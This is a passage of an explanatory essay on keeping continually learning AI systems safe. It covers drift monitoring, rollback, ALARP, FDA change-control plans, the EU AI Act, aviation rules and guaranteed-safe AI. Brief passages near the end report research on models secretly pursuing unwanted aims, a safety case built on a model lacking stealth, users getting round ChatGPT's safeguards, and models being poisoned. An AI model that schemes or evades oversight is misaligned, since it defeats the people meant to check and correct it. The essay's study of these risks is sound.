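In a second test, a language model began to receive questions it couldn't answer. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, and the warning came at about step 500, compared with 530 using true labels alone. More capable labelling models gave earlier warnings. In a comparison of five, the warning came on average at step 509 with the weakest model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

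These are useful gains, but most of the delay remained. The image monitors also had a combined error allowance of 25%, and a hospital that wanted fewer false warnings would have to accept a longer delay.

### Correcting predictions after each mistake

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a system's prediction ranges after each outcome instead of giving a warning. For example, a program might predict a range for a patient's blood pressure an hour ahead and aim for that range to contain the true value 90% of the time. An ordinary conformal method sets the width of the range from past errors, which works if new patients resemble the old ones.

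Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that condition. Their method keeps a working miss rate, which starts at the target of 10% and determines how wide the next range will be. After each outcome,

next working rate = current working rate + γ × (target − miss),

where miss is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With their step size, γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss. A larger γ makes the method react faster but also makes the ranges less stable.

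With these settings, the actual miss rate over T predictions differs from the 10% target by at most about 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000. This bound holds for any data, including data from an outbreak or from patients on a new drug.

The guarantee holds because the working rate can't go far below 0 or above 1. Below 0, the range includes every possible value and cannot miss, and above 1, it is empty and always misses. The misses therefore balance out eventually, but the ranges may still be useless to a nurse. A program that gave nine patients a range including every possible blood pressure and the tenth an empty range would also miss exactly 10% of the time.

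*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. Starting from a working rate of 10%, a sudden change could cause up to 23 misses in a row before the range became unlimited. The yearly average might still look fine even if all those misses fell on one ward in one night.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on price swings in 12 stocks. Its hit rate stayed close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a method with a fixed working rate failed badly. But they measured the hit rate over 500 trading days at a time, so a month in which every prediction missed would lower it by only about four percentage points.

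An average over all patients can also hide harm to a group. If 90% of patients are under 75 and the program misses 5% of their values, it can miss 55% of the values for older patients and still meet its 10% target.

Separate monitors for each group would reveal this, but they need more data. With ten groups, the hospital could keep the total chance of a false warning at 5% by raising each betting test's threshold from 20 to 200. Detecting a rise in harm from 1% to 5% would then take about 128 patients from the affected group, or about two and a half years if that group had one septic patient a week.

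### Late and missing reports

All the delays so far apply only if the hospital learns of each harm immediately. If organ damage takes a month to confirm, about 26 more septic patients will pass through the hospital before the warning, and one or two more will be harmed. Frequent updates make late outcomes harder to use. At Cursor's fastest rate of one update every five hours, if a security hole takes a month to discover, the model will have been updated about 144 times since it wrote the faulty code.

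Unreported harm is worse, because waiting doesn't help. If staff report only half of the harms, a true rate of 5% looks like 2.5%. With a bet of 4, the score then tends to grow almost not at all, so the timing of a warning depends largely on luck. Even with the best bet for a reported rate of 2.5%, the warning would take about 373 patients, about 19 of whom would be harmed.

Silent failures are likely to go unreported, so the hospital shouldn't rely on complaints alone. Reviewing a random sample of patients who never triggered an alert would take staff time, but it would find harms that nobody had connected with the software. This problem is harder for chatbot companies, because they may never learn what a user did after the conversation ended.

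### Returning to an earlier version

A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. The fastest response is often to roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

By the time the betting test gives its warning, the hospital may have installed a dozen versions since the harm began, and the score doesn't show which one caused it. The cause may also be something other than an update, such as the new heart drug, which the earlier versions would be wrong about too. The hospital could investigate by running the old version on half of its wards and the new one on the rest. If harm is equally common in both halves, the update is probably not the cause. With three septic patients a week in each half, though, this comparison could take months.

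A rollback also requires a saved copy of everything that changed. For an agent, this includes its memory, tools and surrounding program as well as its weights. Even after a rollback, the records from the bad period remain in the hospital's database, so the next retraining could bring the fault back unless somebody excludes or corrects those records.

Since a rollback is fairly easy to do and to reverse, the hospital could require less evidence for it than for withdrawing the alarm. Rolling back at a score of 5 instead of 20 would raise the limit on false warnings to 20% but cut the estimated wait from 73 patients to 39.

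Banerjee and Raju's *CENTRY* (2026) proposes automating the choice of response. A program estimates how much risk comes from a system's data, hardware and models, decides how to restrict or change them, and learns from the results. Banerjee and Raju prove that, under certain assumptions, the program's average performance eventually at least matches that of the best fixed policy.

But they warn that this result does not guarantee safety at each step. A response's success in reducing harm is "not implied by low policy regret or good prediction", so the operator has to measure how often responses work in the actual system. If a successful response lowers the risk by one unit and a failed one lets it rise by up to three, their theorem rules out an expected increase only when responses succeed at least 75% of the time. A hospital could start by practising rollbacks before it needs one and recording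 how often the old version is restored correctly.

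## What does designing for the least harm involve?

Monitoring and rollback limit harm that has already started. Designers who want to minimise harm also try beforehand to make it less likely and less severe. They accept that some harm will remain, so they need a way to decide when they have done enough.

### Reducing ignorance as well as risk

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities. An event counts as harmful only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so a bad film recommendation is not a safety problem.

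Suppose two versions of the sepsis alarm both have an estimated miss rate of 8%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 9% for the first and from 2% to 20% for the second. Varshney's definition favours the first. One practical reason for this preference, given in *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), is that choosing the less uncertain option keeps the risk within tighter bounds.

Ordinary training ignores the difference because it seeks the lowest average error on the training records. Varshney points out that those records may contain almost no patients of a certain kind, so the model's behaviour towards such patients depends on assumptions built into the training method. A hospital also treats a limited number of people, so with bad luck its results can be much worse than the long-run average. The usual error measures are based on how far a prediction was from the truth, which may have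 little to do with how much the mistake harmed the patient.

### Four engineering strategies

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney applies each category to machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by filling an airship with a nonflammable gas instead of hydrogen. In machine learning, Varshney recommends using models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs that do not cause the outcome. For example, an alarm that uses the ward number as an input could fail when the hospital rearranges its wards. Removing that input may make the alarm slightly less accurate before the change. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) adds that explaining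 a complex model afterwards doesn't count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions.

Safety reserves provide more strength than the expected conditions require. Engineers who give a bridge a safety factor of 2 design it to carry twice the greatest load it should ever meet. Varshney's equivalent is to choose the model with the smallest value of

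largest ratio, over all plausible conditions, of (model's error) / (lowest achievable error in those conditions).

Suppose version A of the alarm misses 5% of septic patients in ordinary weeks and 20% during outbreaks, while version B misses 7% and 12%. If the best achievable rates are 5% and 10%, A's miss rate is at worst 2 times the best achievable and B's is at worst 1.4 times, so this rule selects B. But A misses fewer patients overall if fewer than a fifth of septic patients are seen during outbreaks. B is the safer choice for a hospital that doesn't know how common outbreaks will be.

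A system that fails safely does no harm when it stops working. A train's dead man's handle, for instance, stops the train if the driver falls asleep. A model can similarly withhold a prediction and pass the case to a person. Designers often have it do this when a case falls close to the border between two answers, but Varshney warns that this rule works only where the model has had plenty of examples to learn from. Elsewhere the position of the border is partly a guess, so a person should always examine patients with rare combinations of features, for example. The National Academies describe a middle course in which an uncertain system acts cautiously while collecting more information. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, and an alarm could prompt a second blood-pressure reading.

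Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core design, such as audits, staff training and posted warnings. Varshney suggests using software that warns inexperienced users when they set up a model badly, and publishing the code and data so that outsiders can look for hazards.

### As low as reasonably practicable

All of these measures take money or time, or reduce accuracy. British workplace law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces this. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the test comes from a 1949 court case about a road in a coal mine. The court held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised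 knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

This test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. For example, an extra check on updates might cost £300,000 and prevent harm valued at £200,000. Ordinary analysis would not justify the check, but ALARP would probably require it, since the cost is only one and a half times the benefit. HSE has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but it sets a higher threshold when the initial risk is higher.

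HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* adds upper and lower limits. HSE normally considers a risk unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if a worker's chance of death from it exceeds one in 1,000 per year, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. Below one in a million per year, HSE considers the risk broadly acceptable and usually asks for no further reduction unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. Between these limits, people may tolerate the risk for its benefits, provided it is ALARP. HSE calls these figures guidelines. They concern risks from work activities and would not transfer directly to septic patients, who already face a much higher risk of death.

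The operator first judges whether a risk is ALARP, HSE's inspectors check that judgement, and the courts make the final decision. HSE says the limits come from deliberation and negotiation, and reflect both what the people affected value and what is practicable. It also tells its inspectors that ALARP "does not represent zero risk" and that they should expect some harm even where an operator has met the standard.

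### Should the hospital freeze its alarm?

To test whether freezing the alarm is the cautious choice, suppose the hospital has given up weekly updates and must either update the alarm monthly or never update it. The figures below are invented and show extra harms per 1,000 septic patients, compared with an alarm that is always up to date and has no faults.

The frozen alarm gets worse as conditions change. It adds 0.1 harms per 1,000 patients in the first month, 0.2 in the second and 1.2 in the twelfth, an average of 0.65 over the year. The updated alarm doesn't get worse in this way, but each monthly update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that adds 20 harms per 1,000 patients for as long as the fault lasts.

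If staff find and remove every fault within a month, the expected extra harm is 1% of 20, or 0.2. If faults last four months, any of the last four updates could be causing harm. The expected extra harm then rises to 0.8 by the fourth month, stays there, and averages 0.7 over the year.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen alarm | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| Updated, faults last one month | 0.2 | 0.2 |
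| Updated, faults last four months | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Updated, faults last nine months | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In the first year, the updated alarm is safer if staff find faults within three months, and the frozen one is slightly safer if they take four. Some faults, such as an alarm that goes silent on a whole ward, would be obvious within days, but subtler ones could last much longer. If the tolerated harm rate is 1% and a fault raises the actual rate to 3%, even the best version of the betting test would need about 230 septic patients to detect the rise, which would take just over nine months at this hospital. By the second year, the frozen alarm has aged so much that updating is at least as safe in every case in the table.

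The hospital could also update less often. If it updates every three months and each fault lasts four months, ageing adds an average of 0.1 in the first year and faults add about 0.2, which is less than half the total for either original option. This assumes that a quarterly update is no more likely to be faulty than a monthly one, even though it has to adjust to more change.

These are all averages, and the two options differ more in their worst years. With monthly updates, the first year has an 89% chance of being free of faults. But one fault that lasts four months adds 6.7 harms per 1,000 over the year, ten times as many as freezing adds. A hospital mainly concerned about its worst year might therefore freeze the alarm for the first year, even if it can find faults quickly enough that updating would cause less harm on average.

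### How quickly real models age

With 300 septic patients a year, 0.65 extra harms per 1,000 patients is about one extra harm every five years, so the hospital could never measure ageing this slow from its own records. Larger studies give a better idea of how quickly models age.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Their model estimated each child's chance of admission, and they added up these chances to predict how many beds would be needed that day, typically about 38. Without retraining, the average daily error grew from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell from 2.5 to 1.8. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly over the five years, but retraining every two months was.

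The researchers ran the model on old records, so nobody acted on its predictions and no feedback loop could form. A sepsis alarm that changes treatment might benefit less from frequent retraining.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* also provides some direct evidence about sepsis. It tested a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and gave seven more false alarms among the other 89. One extra miss in 11, spread evenly over nine years, is about 0.8 extra misses per 1,000 septic patients each month. The invented figure of 0.1 harms would be about right if one extra miss in eight led to harm.

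Models can also age suddenly. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) mentions a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Its operators then temporarily switched it off.

Models can also lose accuracy in a way that is easy to repair. The never-retrained model in Perth remained fairly good at ranking children by their chance of admission, but its estimates became too low. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* reports that a model of deaths in intensive care still ranked patients well but came to predict too many deaths. Correcting the baseline risk can fix such errors without retraining the whole model, and because it changes so little, it is probably also less likely to introduce a fault. Davis and colleagues updated three models of surgical complications only when a monitor found that the predicted risks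 had drifted from the observed ones. Over ten years, the models needed two, four and six corrections.

### Recording the harm that remains

Whichever option the hospital chooses, somebody should write down how much risk remains and how they know. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a format for such records, published in November. It covers the whole system in use, including its tools, permissions and safeguards as well as its model. For harm that follows from a failure,

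expected harm = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm.

If the sepsis alarm misses 10% of septic patients, staff fail to notice 20% of those in time, and each patient missed by both spends five extra days in intensive care, the expected harm is 0.1 extra days per septic patient. The hospital could halve this by improving either the alarm or the nurses' checks. It needs separate evidence for each factor in the calculation.

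R-BED distinguishes two other kinds of harm, which testing for failures would not reveal. A system can cause harm while working as its designers intended, as when the alarm keeps sounding for a dying patient who wants only comfort care. People can also misuse it, for instance by using its scores to decide who gets a bed.

For each risk, the record must contain either an upper bound or an explicit statement that nobody can give one. Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers try 25 times to force through a refund above the limit, and none succeeds. The 95% interval for the success rate extends to 13.7%, above the tolerated 10%, so the claim that the system blocks such refunds stays unresolved. After engineers add a check outside the model, independent testers make 60 attempts without success. The upper bound falls to 6.0%, and the record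 supports the claim for that version only. The record contains no figure for harm caused by the refund policy itself, because there are no data on outcomes.

When part of the system changes, R-BED discards only the evidence that depended on that part. In the refund example, a small change to the instructions invalidates no evidence, while a major change to the model invalidates the tests of oversized refunds. This would save a hospital a lot of work, but Srivastava acknowledges that the rules don't cover many small changes that add up. That is a serious gap for a learning system, which may change slightly every week and never trigger a full review. Srivastava also says nobody has tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

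### Objections and replies

Average harm can fall while one group of patients does worse. Davis and colleagues studied 1.7 million operations at hospitals for US military veterans. Their models initially detected a smaller share of cases among women than among men, with a gap of 14 percentage points for readmission and 18 for pneumonia. Updating the models to suit the whole population sometimes narrowed the gaps between groups, sometimes widened them and sometimes made no difference.

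Designers can respond by limiting the risk to each person or group as well as the average risk. HSE assesses risk for hypothetical people, such as the one most exposed to a hazard. Varshney suggests a safety factor between groups, so that one group's risk is at most a set multiple of another's. These limits answer the objection in principle, but enforcing them takes data. The first year of Davis and colleagues' data included 172,000 operations, but women had fewer than 8% of them, and the estimates for women were imprecise. A hospital with 300 septic patients a year would have far less precise estimates for its smaller groups.

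The probability of a rare disaster is also very hard to estimate. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. Analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life saved, and that the money would save more lives elsewhere. Hansson argues that a good engineer would still include lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. People believed the Titanic was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Aven's *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* similarly describes as myths the claims that risk equals expected value and that cost-benefit analysis can verify that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

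In the hospital, the nurses' routine checks limit the harm if the alarm fails. Two good years with the alarm are weak evidence of how well it will work after next month's update, though they may lead managers to want to cut those checks.

Hansson's argument doesn't show when to stop adding barriers, since any calculation that another one is unnecessary might also be wrong. HSE warns its inspectors against this "belt and braces" approach and lets them require a barrier only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. On the analysts' figures, the lifeboats might fail that test. But HSE also believes society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. R-BED is a partial solution because it tests whether an organisation could withstand a severe but plausible event, without requiring a probability. Somebody still has to decide which events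 are plausible, which is one reason some researchers would rather have a proof of safety.

A third worry is that "practicable" can become an excuse for weak measures. HSE's rules prevent some of this. An operator can't argue that it is unable to afford a measure, and even a practice the whole industry follows may not be good enough. If several options have acceptable costs, the operator must choose the one with the lowest residual risk, even if another is much cheaper.

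These rules work best where good practice already exists, which HSE establishes through discussions with employers, trade unions and others. A new technology may have no established good practice, so operators and inspectors have to compare costs and benefits directly, using the kind of estimates that Hansson distrusts. HSE also accepts that an old plant may carry more residual risk than a new one, because improving it can cost more. A hospital could use the same argument to keep a frozen alarm long after better ones were available. To challenge this, a regulator would need its own evidence of how the alarm's performance had changed over time.

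## How do regulators approve a system that will change?

Regulators usually approve a product by examining evidence about one version of it. They can make the manufacturer apply again when the product changes, or approve certain changes in advance. For a system that changes continuously, they might have to approve the learning process itself. Aviation authorities have concentrated on fixed versions, while US medical-device rules and the EU's AI Act allow some changes that the manufacturer planned beforehand.

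### Aviation starts with fixed versions

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA separates learned AI from learning AI because the two have to be checked differently. Designers can check each new version of a learned system before release, although the time this takes limits how often they can update it. For a system that learns in flight, they would have to show that the learning itself is safe or build the checks into the operating environment. The FAA suggests that this may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or repeated certification.

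The FAA's roadmap made learning AI a lower priority and expected research on assuring its safety to remain at an early stage for more than three years. None of the listed milestones is specific to it. Even learned AI, which stays fixed after training, is hard to assure, because aircraft engineers normally trace each part of a design back to a requirement, and nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The FAA therefore wants to gain experience first in low-risk uses, such as small drones and experimental aircraft.

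It also plans research on runtime safeguards, including the question of why designers would keep a safe backup in reserve if it can guarantee safety. The answer is easy for Auto GCAS, because its backup can only roll the aircraft and pull up, so it can't fly a mission. But designers of other systems may have to justify the extra risk of using the more capable controller.

Two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, also plan to exclude systems that learn during use from the first edition of their machine learning standard. Their joint committee has worked on machine learning since 2019. A groundwork document from EUROCAE (2021) limited the planned standard to offline learning, meaning training before use. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, says that the first edition will cover only non-adaptive models trained on labelled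 examples and will exclude any system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the two worst of aviation's five categories. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A second edition will add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been moving from case-by-case conditions towards general rules. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that the agency was already applying its early guidance to individual certification projects. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025)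 reports that the specifications cover systems that assist or collaborate with people, whether trained with or without labelled examples. How a model is trained doesn't determine whether it may keep learning in flight, and EASA's own summary doesn't mention in-service learning. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

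In practice, an airline supplier that wants to improve a model from flight data has to do it on the ground, one version at a time. That restriction looks reasonable after the X-15 crash, which involved a controller that adjusted little more than its gain.

### Approving a plan for changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software such as the sepsis alarm. Since December 2022, US law has let it authorise a device together with a plan for changing it. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance of August 2025, recommends three parts, which FDA's 2024 version of the same guidance explains in detail:

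- The description of modifications lists the changes and how they will affect performance. The alarm's manufacturer might list retraining on recent records from adult wards and adding one blood test as an input. The FDA recommends a small number of changes, each specific enough to test.
- The modification protocol says how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance. The test records have to be separate from the training records and should generally come from different hospitals.
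- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

If a new version of the alarm is on the list and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it. The FDA does not intend to review such changes again, so safety depends almost entirely on the protocol's quality, including whether it limits the total chance of error across repeated tests.

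The guidance also covers updates that software installs automatically, which it calls continuous learning. The FDA says these updates add complexity and that it will consider the benefits and risks of each device. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what automatic updates can do, and encourages them to discuss these plans with the agency before applying. For the alarm, one boundary might be that a person must review any update that changes more than 5% of the alerts. The guidance leaves open the possibility of automatic updates, which the draft aviation standard excludes, but it doesn't specify how strict the boundaries should be.

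The plan must also state whether a change will be the same on every device or vary, for instance between hospitals. A version trained on one hospital's records may suit its patients better but is harder to test. A hospital with 300 septic patients a year can supply only 300 cases a year to test its own version, while a manufacturer with 50 similar hospitals could test a shared version on 15,000.

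A significant change will probably need a new application if it isn't in the plan, or if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol when making it. A change to the plan itself will generally need one too. Extending the alarm to children would probably need an application, because it changes whom the device is for. So would adding the new heart drug as an input, unless the plan already listed it. Minor changes never needed an application and only have to be documented.

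One rule gives some protection against bio-creep, the gradual decline that can follow from accepting a series of slightly worse products. Many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. A competitor therefore can't use a year of small declines in the original alarm's performance to justify a worse alarm of its own. The protection ends once the FDA clears the changed version in a later application, because manufacturers can then use that version for the comparison.

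Few manufacturers have used these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. A modification protocol was reported for 83% of the devices with plans, and an impact assessment for 72%. Because the researchers worked from FDA databases, some of the missing protocols and assessments may be absent only from the published records, not from the plans themselves.

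Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. Timing probably explains part of it, since the FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023 and issued its final guidance only in December 2024. The plans are also optional, according to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers. A company that rarely retrains its model may find it easier to apply for each change. The figure therefore shows only that the manufacturers of the other 751 devices have no advance permission for significant changes, not that those devices never change.

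### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its main safety duties on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and much of the software used in decisions about hiring or credit. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and to control those that remain. The provider must then judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Unlike ALARP, Article 9 doesn't explicitly excuse the provider from measures whose cost is grossly disproportionate. But the Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, and for many high-risk uses the provider assesses the system itself, so the same company decides how much risk is acceptable and whether its product meets that level. For medical devices in the high-risk category, an outside body must carry out an assessment.

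Article 15 directly addresses systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. This fits a hiring program that learns from its own past selections. It fits the sepsis alarm less well, because successful treatment, rather than biased outputs, makes the alarm's training data misleading. A cautious provider would treat that as a feedback loop too.

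Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes to a learning system are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. This exemption resembles the FDA's plan and raises the same difficulty of deciding how precisely a provider can describe what a system has yet to learn. "The alarm will improve with experience" would presumably be too vague. A list of permitted inputs, a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate would give an assessor something to check.

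Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life, so that they can tell whether it still complies. The plan for the alarm would also have to cover silent failures.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Amendments in 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date would probably apply to the alarm because it is a medical device.

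### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have started to adopt safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that developers mostly use them to argue that a finished model is safe to release. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case during design and maintain it until the system is retired. Aircraft, for example, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests are only part of the evidence.

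Feakins and colleagues want developers to record everything they did to reduce the residual risk. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. One of their examples is work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. A new training method cut the measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, but someone would still have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

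This becomes difficult when the possible harm is enormous. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of human extinction appears to make the risk infinite, and they propose ALARP as a way round this. ALARP probably does not help here, because if the harm counts as infinite, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to it. A developer would have to assign the disaster some finite weight, or follow a separate rule for it, before using ALARP to decide when to stop reducing the risk.

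*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In that case, Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests show Gemini doesn't have both. Barrett and colleagues found that the case sets no quantitative target for reducing risk, so nobody can say how much evidence would be enough. They also found no estimate of the remaining risk and no definition of severe harm.

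Barrett and colleagues also challenged the argument itself. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. This required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, without any stealth. A model with similar access might cause severe harm by mistake.

These criticisms apply to what Google DeepMind published. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, and praised the company for making its argument public and unusually explicit.

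For a changing system, the most important gap concerns how long the safety argument stays valid. The published case covers immediate successors of the model for four months, but does not tie this period to any measurable condition. The argument also depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and the developer is working to improve some of them, since planning and awareness of context make a model more useful. Barrett and colleagues say that a safety case should state when it stops being valid, in terms of the model version, its use and its capabilities. They would require reassessment after a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats.

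Those triggers work for a model that changes every few months, but are impractical for one that changes every few hours, like Cursor's. If only large updates trigger a review, the developer should compare each new version with the last one that people fully reviewed, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

### When every user has a different model

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that continual learning would undermine laws and audits as well as individual safety cases. Some laws, including the AI Act and California's SB 53, apply their strictest rules to models based partly on how much computing power was used to train them. If a model can gain abilities from its users, training compute becomes a less reliable guide to what it can do. There could also be at least as many different models as users, and an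 audit done before release would soon be out of date for all of them.

Liability also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes care to keep its model from discriminating by race, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may have had no way to notice it, while the developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. Rules that target companies instead of models have the same problem, because they also focus on what a developer does before release.

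Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, inspection of individual users' copies, or limits on how developers let models change. Monitoring each person's copy could invade their privacy. Limits on change seem more promising where a company hosts all the copies, since it can block an update centrally, but they would be hard to enforce on a model running on someone's own computer.

Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and accepted that such a model might never be released or might prove harmless. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) share the concern about such models in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They warn that a safe model could become unsafe through deliberate poisoning or by accidentally unlearning its safety training,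 and suggest monitoring after release as a possible remedy. Agents that save notes and tools already raise a milder version of the problem, because two copies with the same weights can behave differently after a month with different users.

### When approval delays a fix

Requiring approval for every change can also cause harm by delaying repairs. Suppose the hospital discovers a fault in the alarm that adds 20 harms per 1,000 septic patients, and the manufacturer has a repair ready. If approval takes three months, about 75 septic patients pass through the hospital in the meantime, and the delay causes an expected 1.5 extra harms. If the repair has a 1% chance of being as bad as the fault, installing it immediately would cause an expected 0.015 extra harms over the same period.

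The case for acting early weakens if a hurried repair could be much worse than the fault. A 10% chance that the repair adds 200 harms per 1,000 would cancel the benefit of acting early. If repairs were exempt from review, manufacturers would also have a reason to describe ordinary updates as urgent repairs.

Advance plans remove the delay for changes that somebody foresaw, which is part of why Dabek and colleagues regret the low uptake. But many urgent repairs respond to something nobody foresaw, such as the heart drug, and a plan is least likely to list those repairs. If an update caused the fault, the hospital may be able to roll back to an approved version while the repair is under review.

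External review of a frontier model can also be slow. The six people on Barrett and colleagues' team each spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case meant to last four months. The same work might take three weeks full-time, which is still a long wait if the model is already causing harm. A regulator could allow immediate changes that only restrict a system, such as removing an agent's permission to send email, and review them afterwards. The regulator would still need to be careful about applying this exception to the sepsis alarm, because restricting the alarm means some patients go without a warning.

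## Can safety be guaranteed, or only made more likely?

Regulators mostly rely on tests and engineering judgement, whether they are approving one version of a system or a plan for changing it. Some researchers think the developers of powerful AI should also have to supply a mathematical guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the best-known proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They think AI testing still lacks such a theory. For example, evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day.

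### Checking one action against a model

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and ideally reflects public deliberation about how much risk to allow. A verifier checks whether an action, or a whole system, meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose the hospital lets an AI system adjust a drip of a drug that raises blood pressure. (All the figures are invented.) A patient's upper reading is 100, and the AI proposes increasing the drip by 5 units. According to the world model, each unit raises the reading by 2 to 6 points over ten minutes, and everything else, including sensor error, can move it by up to 8 points either way. The specification requires a reading between 90 and 160 in ten minutes' time. The verifier works out the extremes:

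lowest = 100 + 5 × 2 − 8 = 102

highest = 100 + 5 × 6 + 8 = 138

Both are within the limits, so the pump makes the change. If the AI had proposed 10 units, the highest possible reading would have been 168, and the verifier would have blocked the change.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at 5 units, so the AI could retrain every night without invalidating the proof. Runtime safeguards for cars have the same advantage, but Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the idea to much harder problems. One of their examples is an AI that translates software from one programming language to another. Its specification is fairly clear: the new program must do what the old one did and must not contain certain kinds of security hole. Another is a medical agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment. Its specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments, which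 mostly restates the goal, and its world model would have to describe the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

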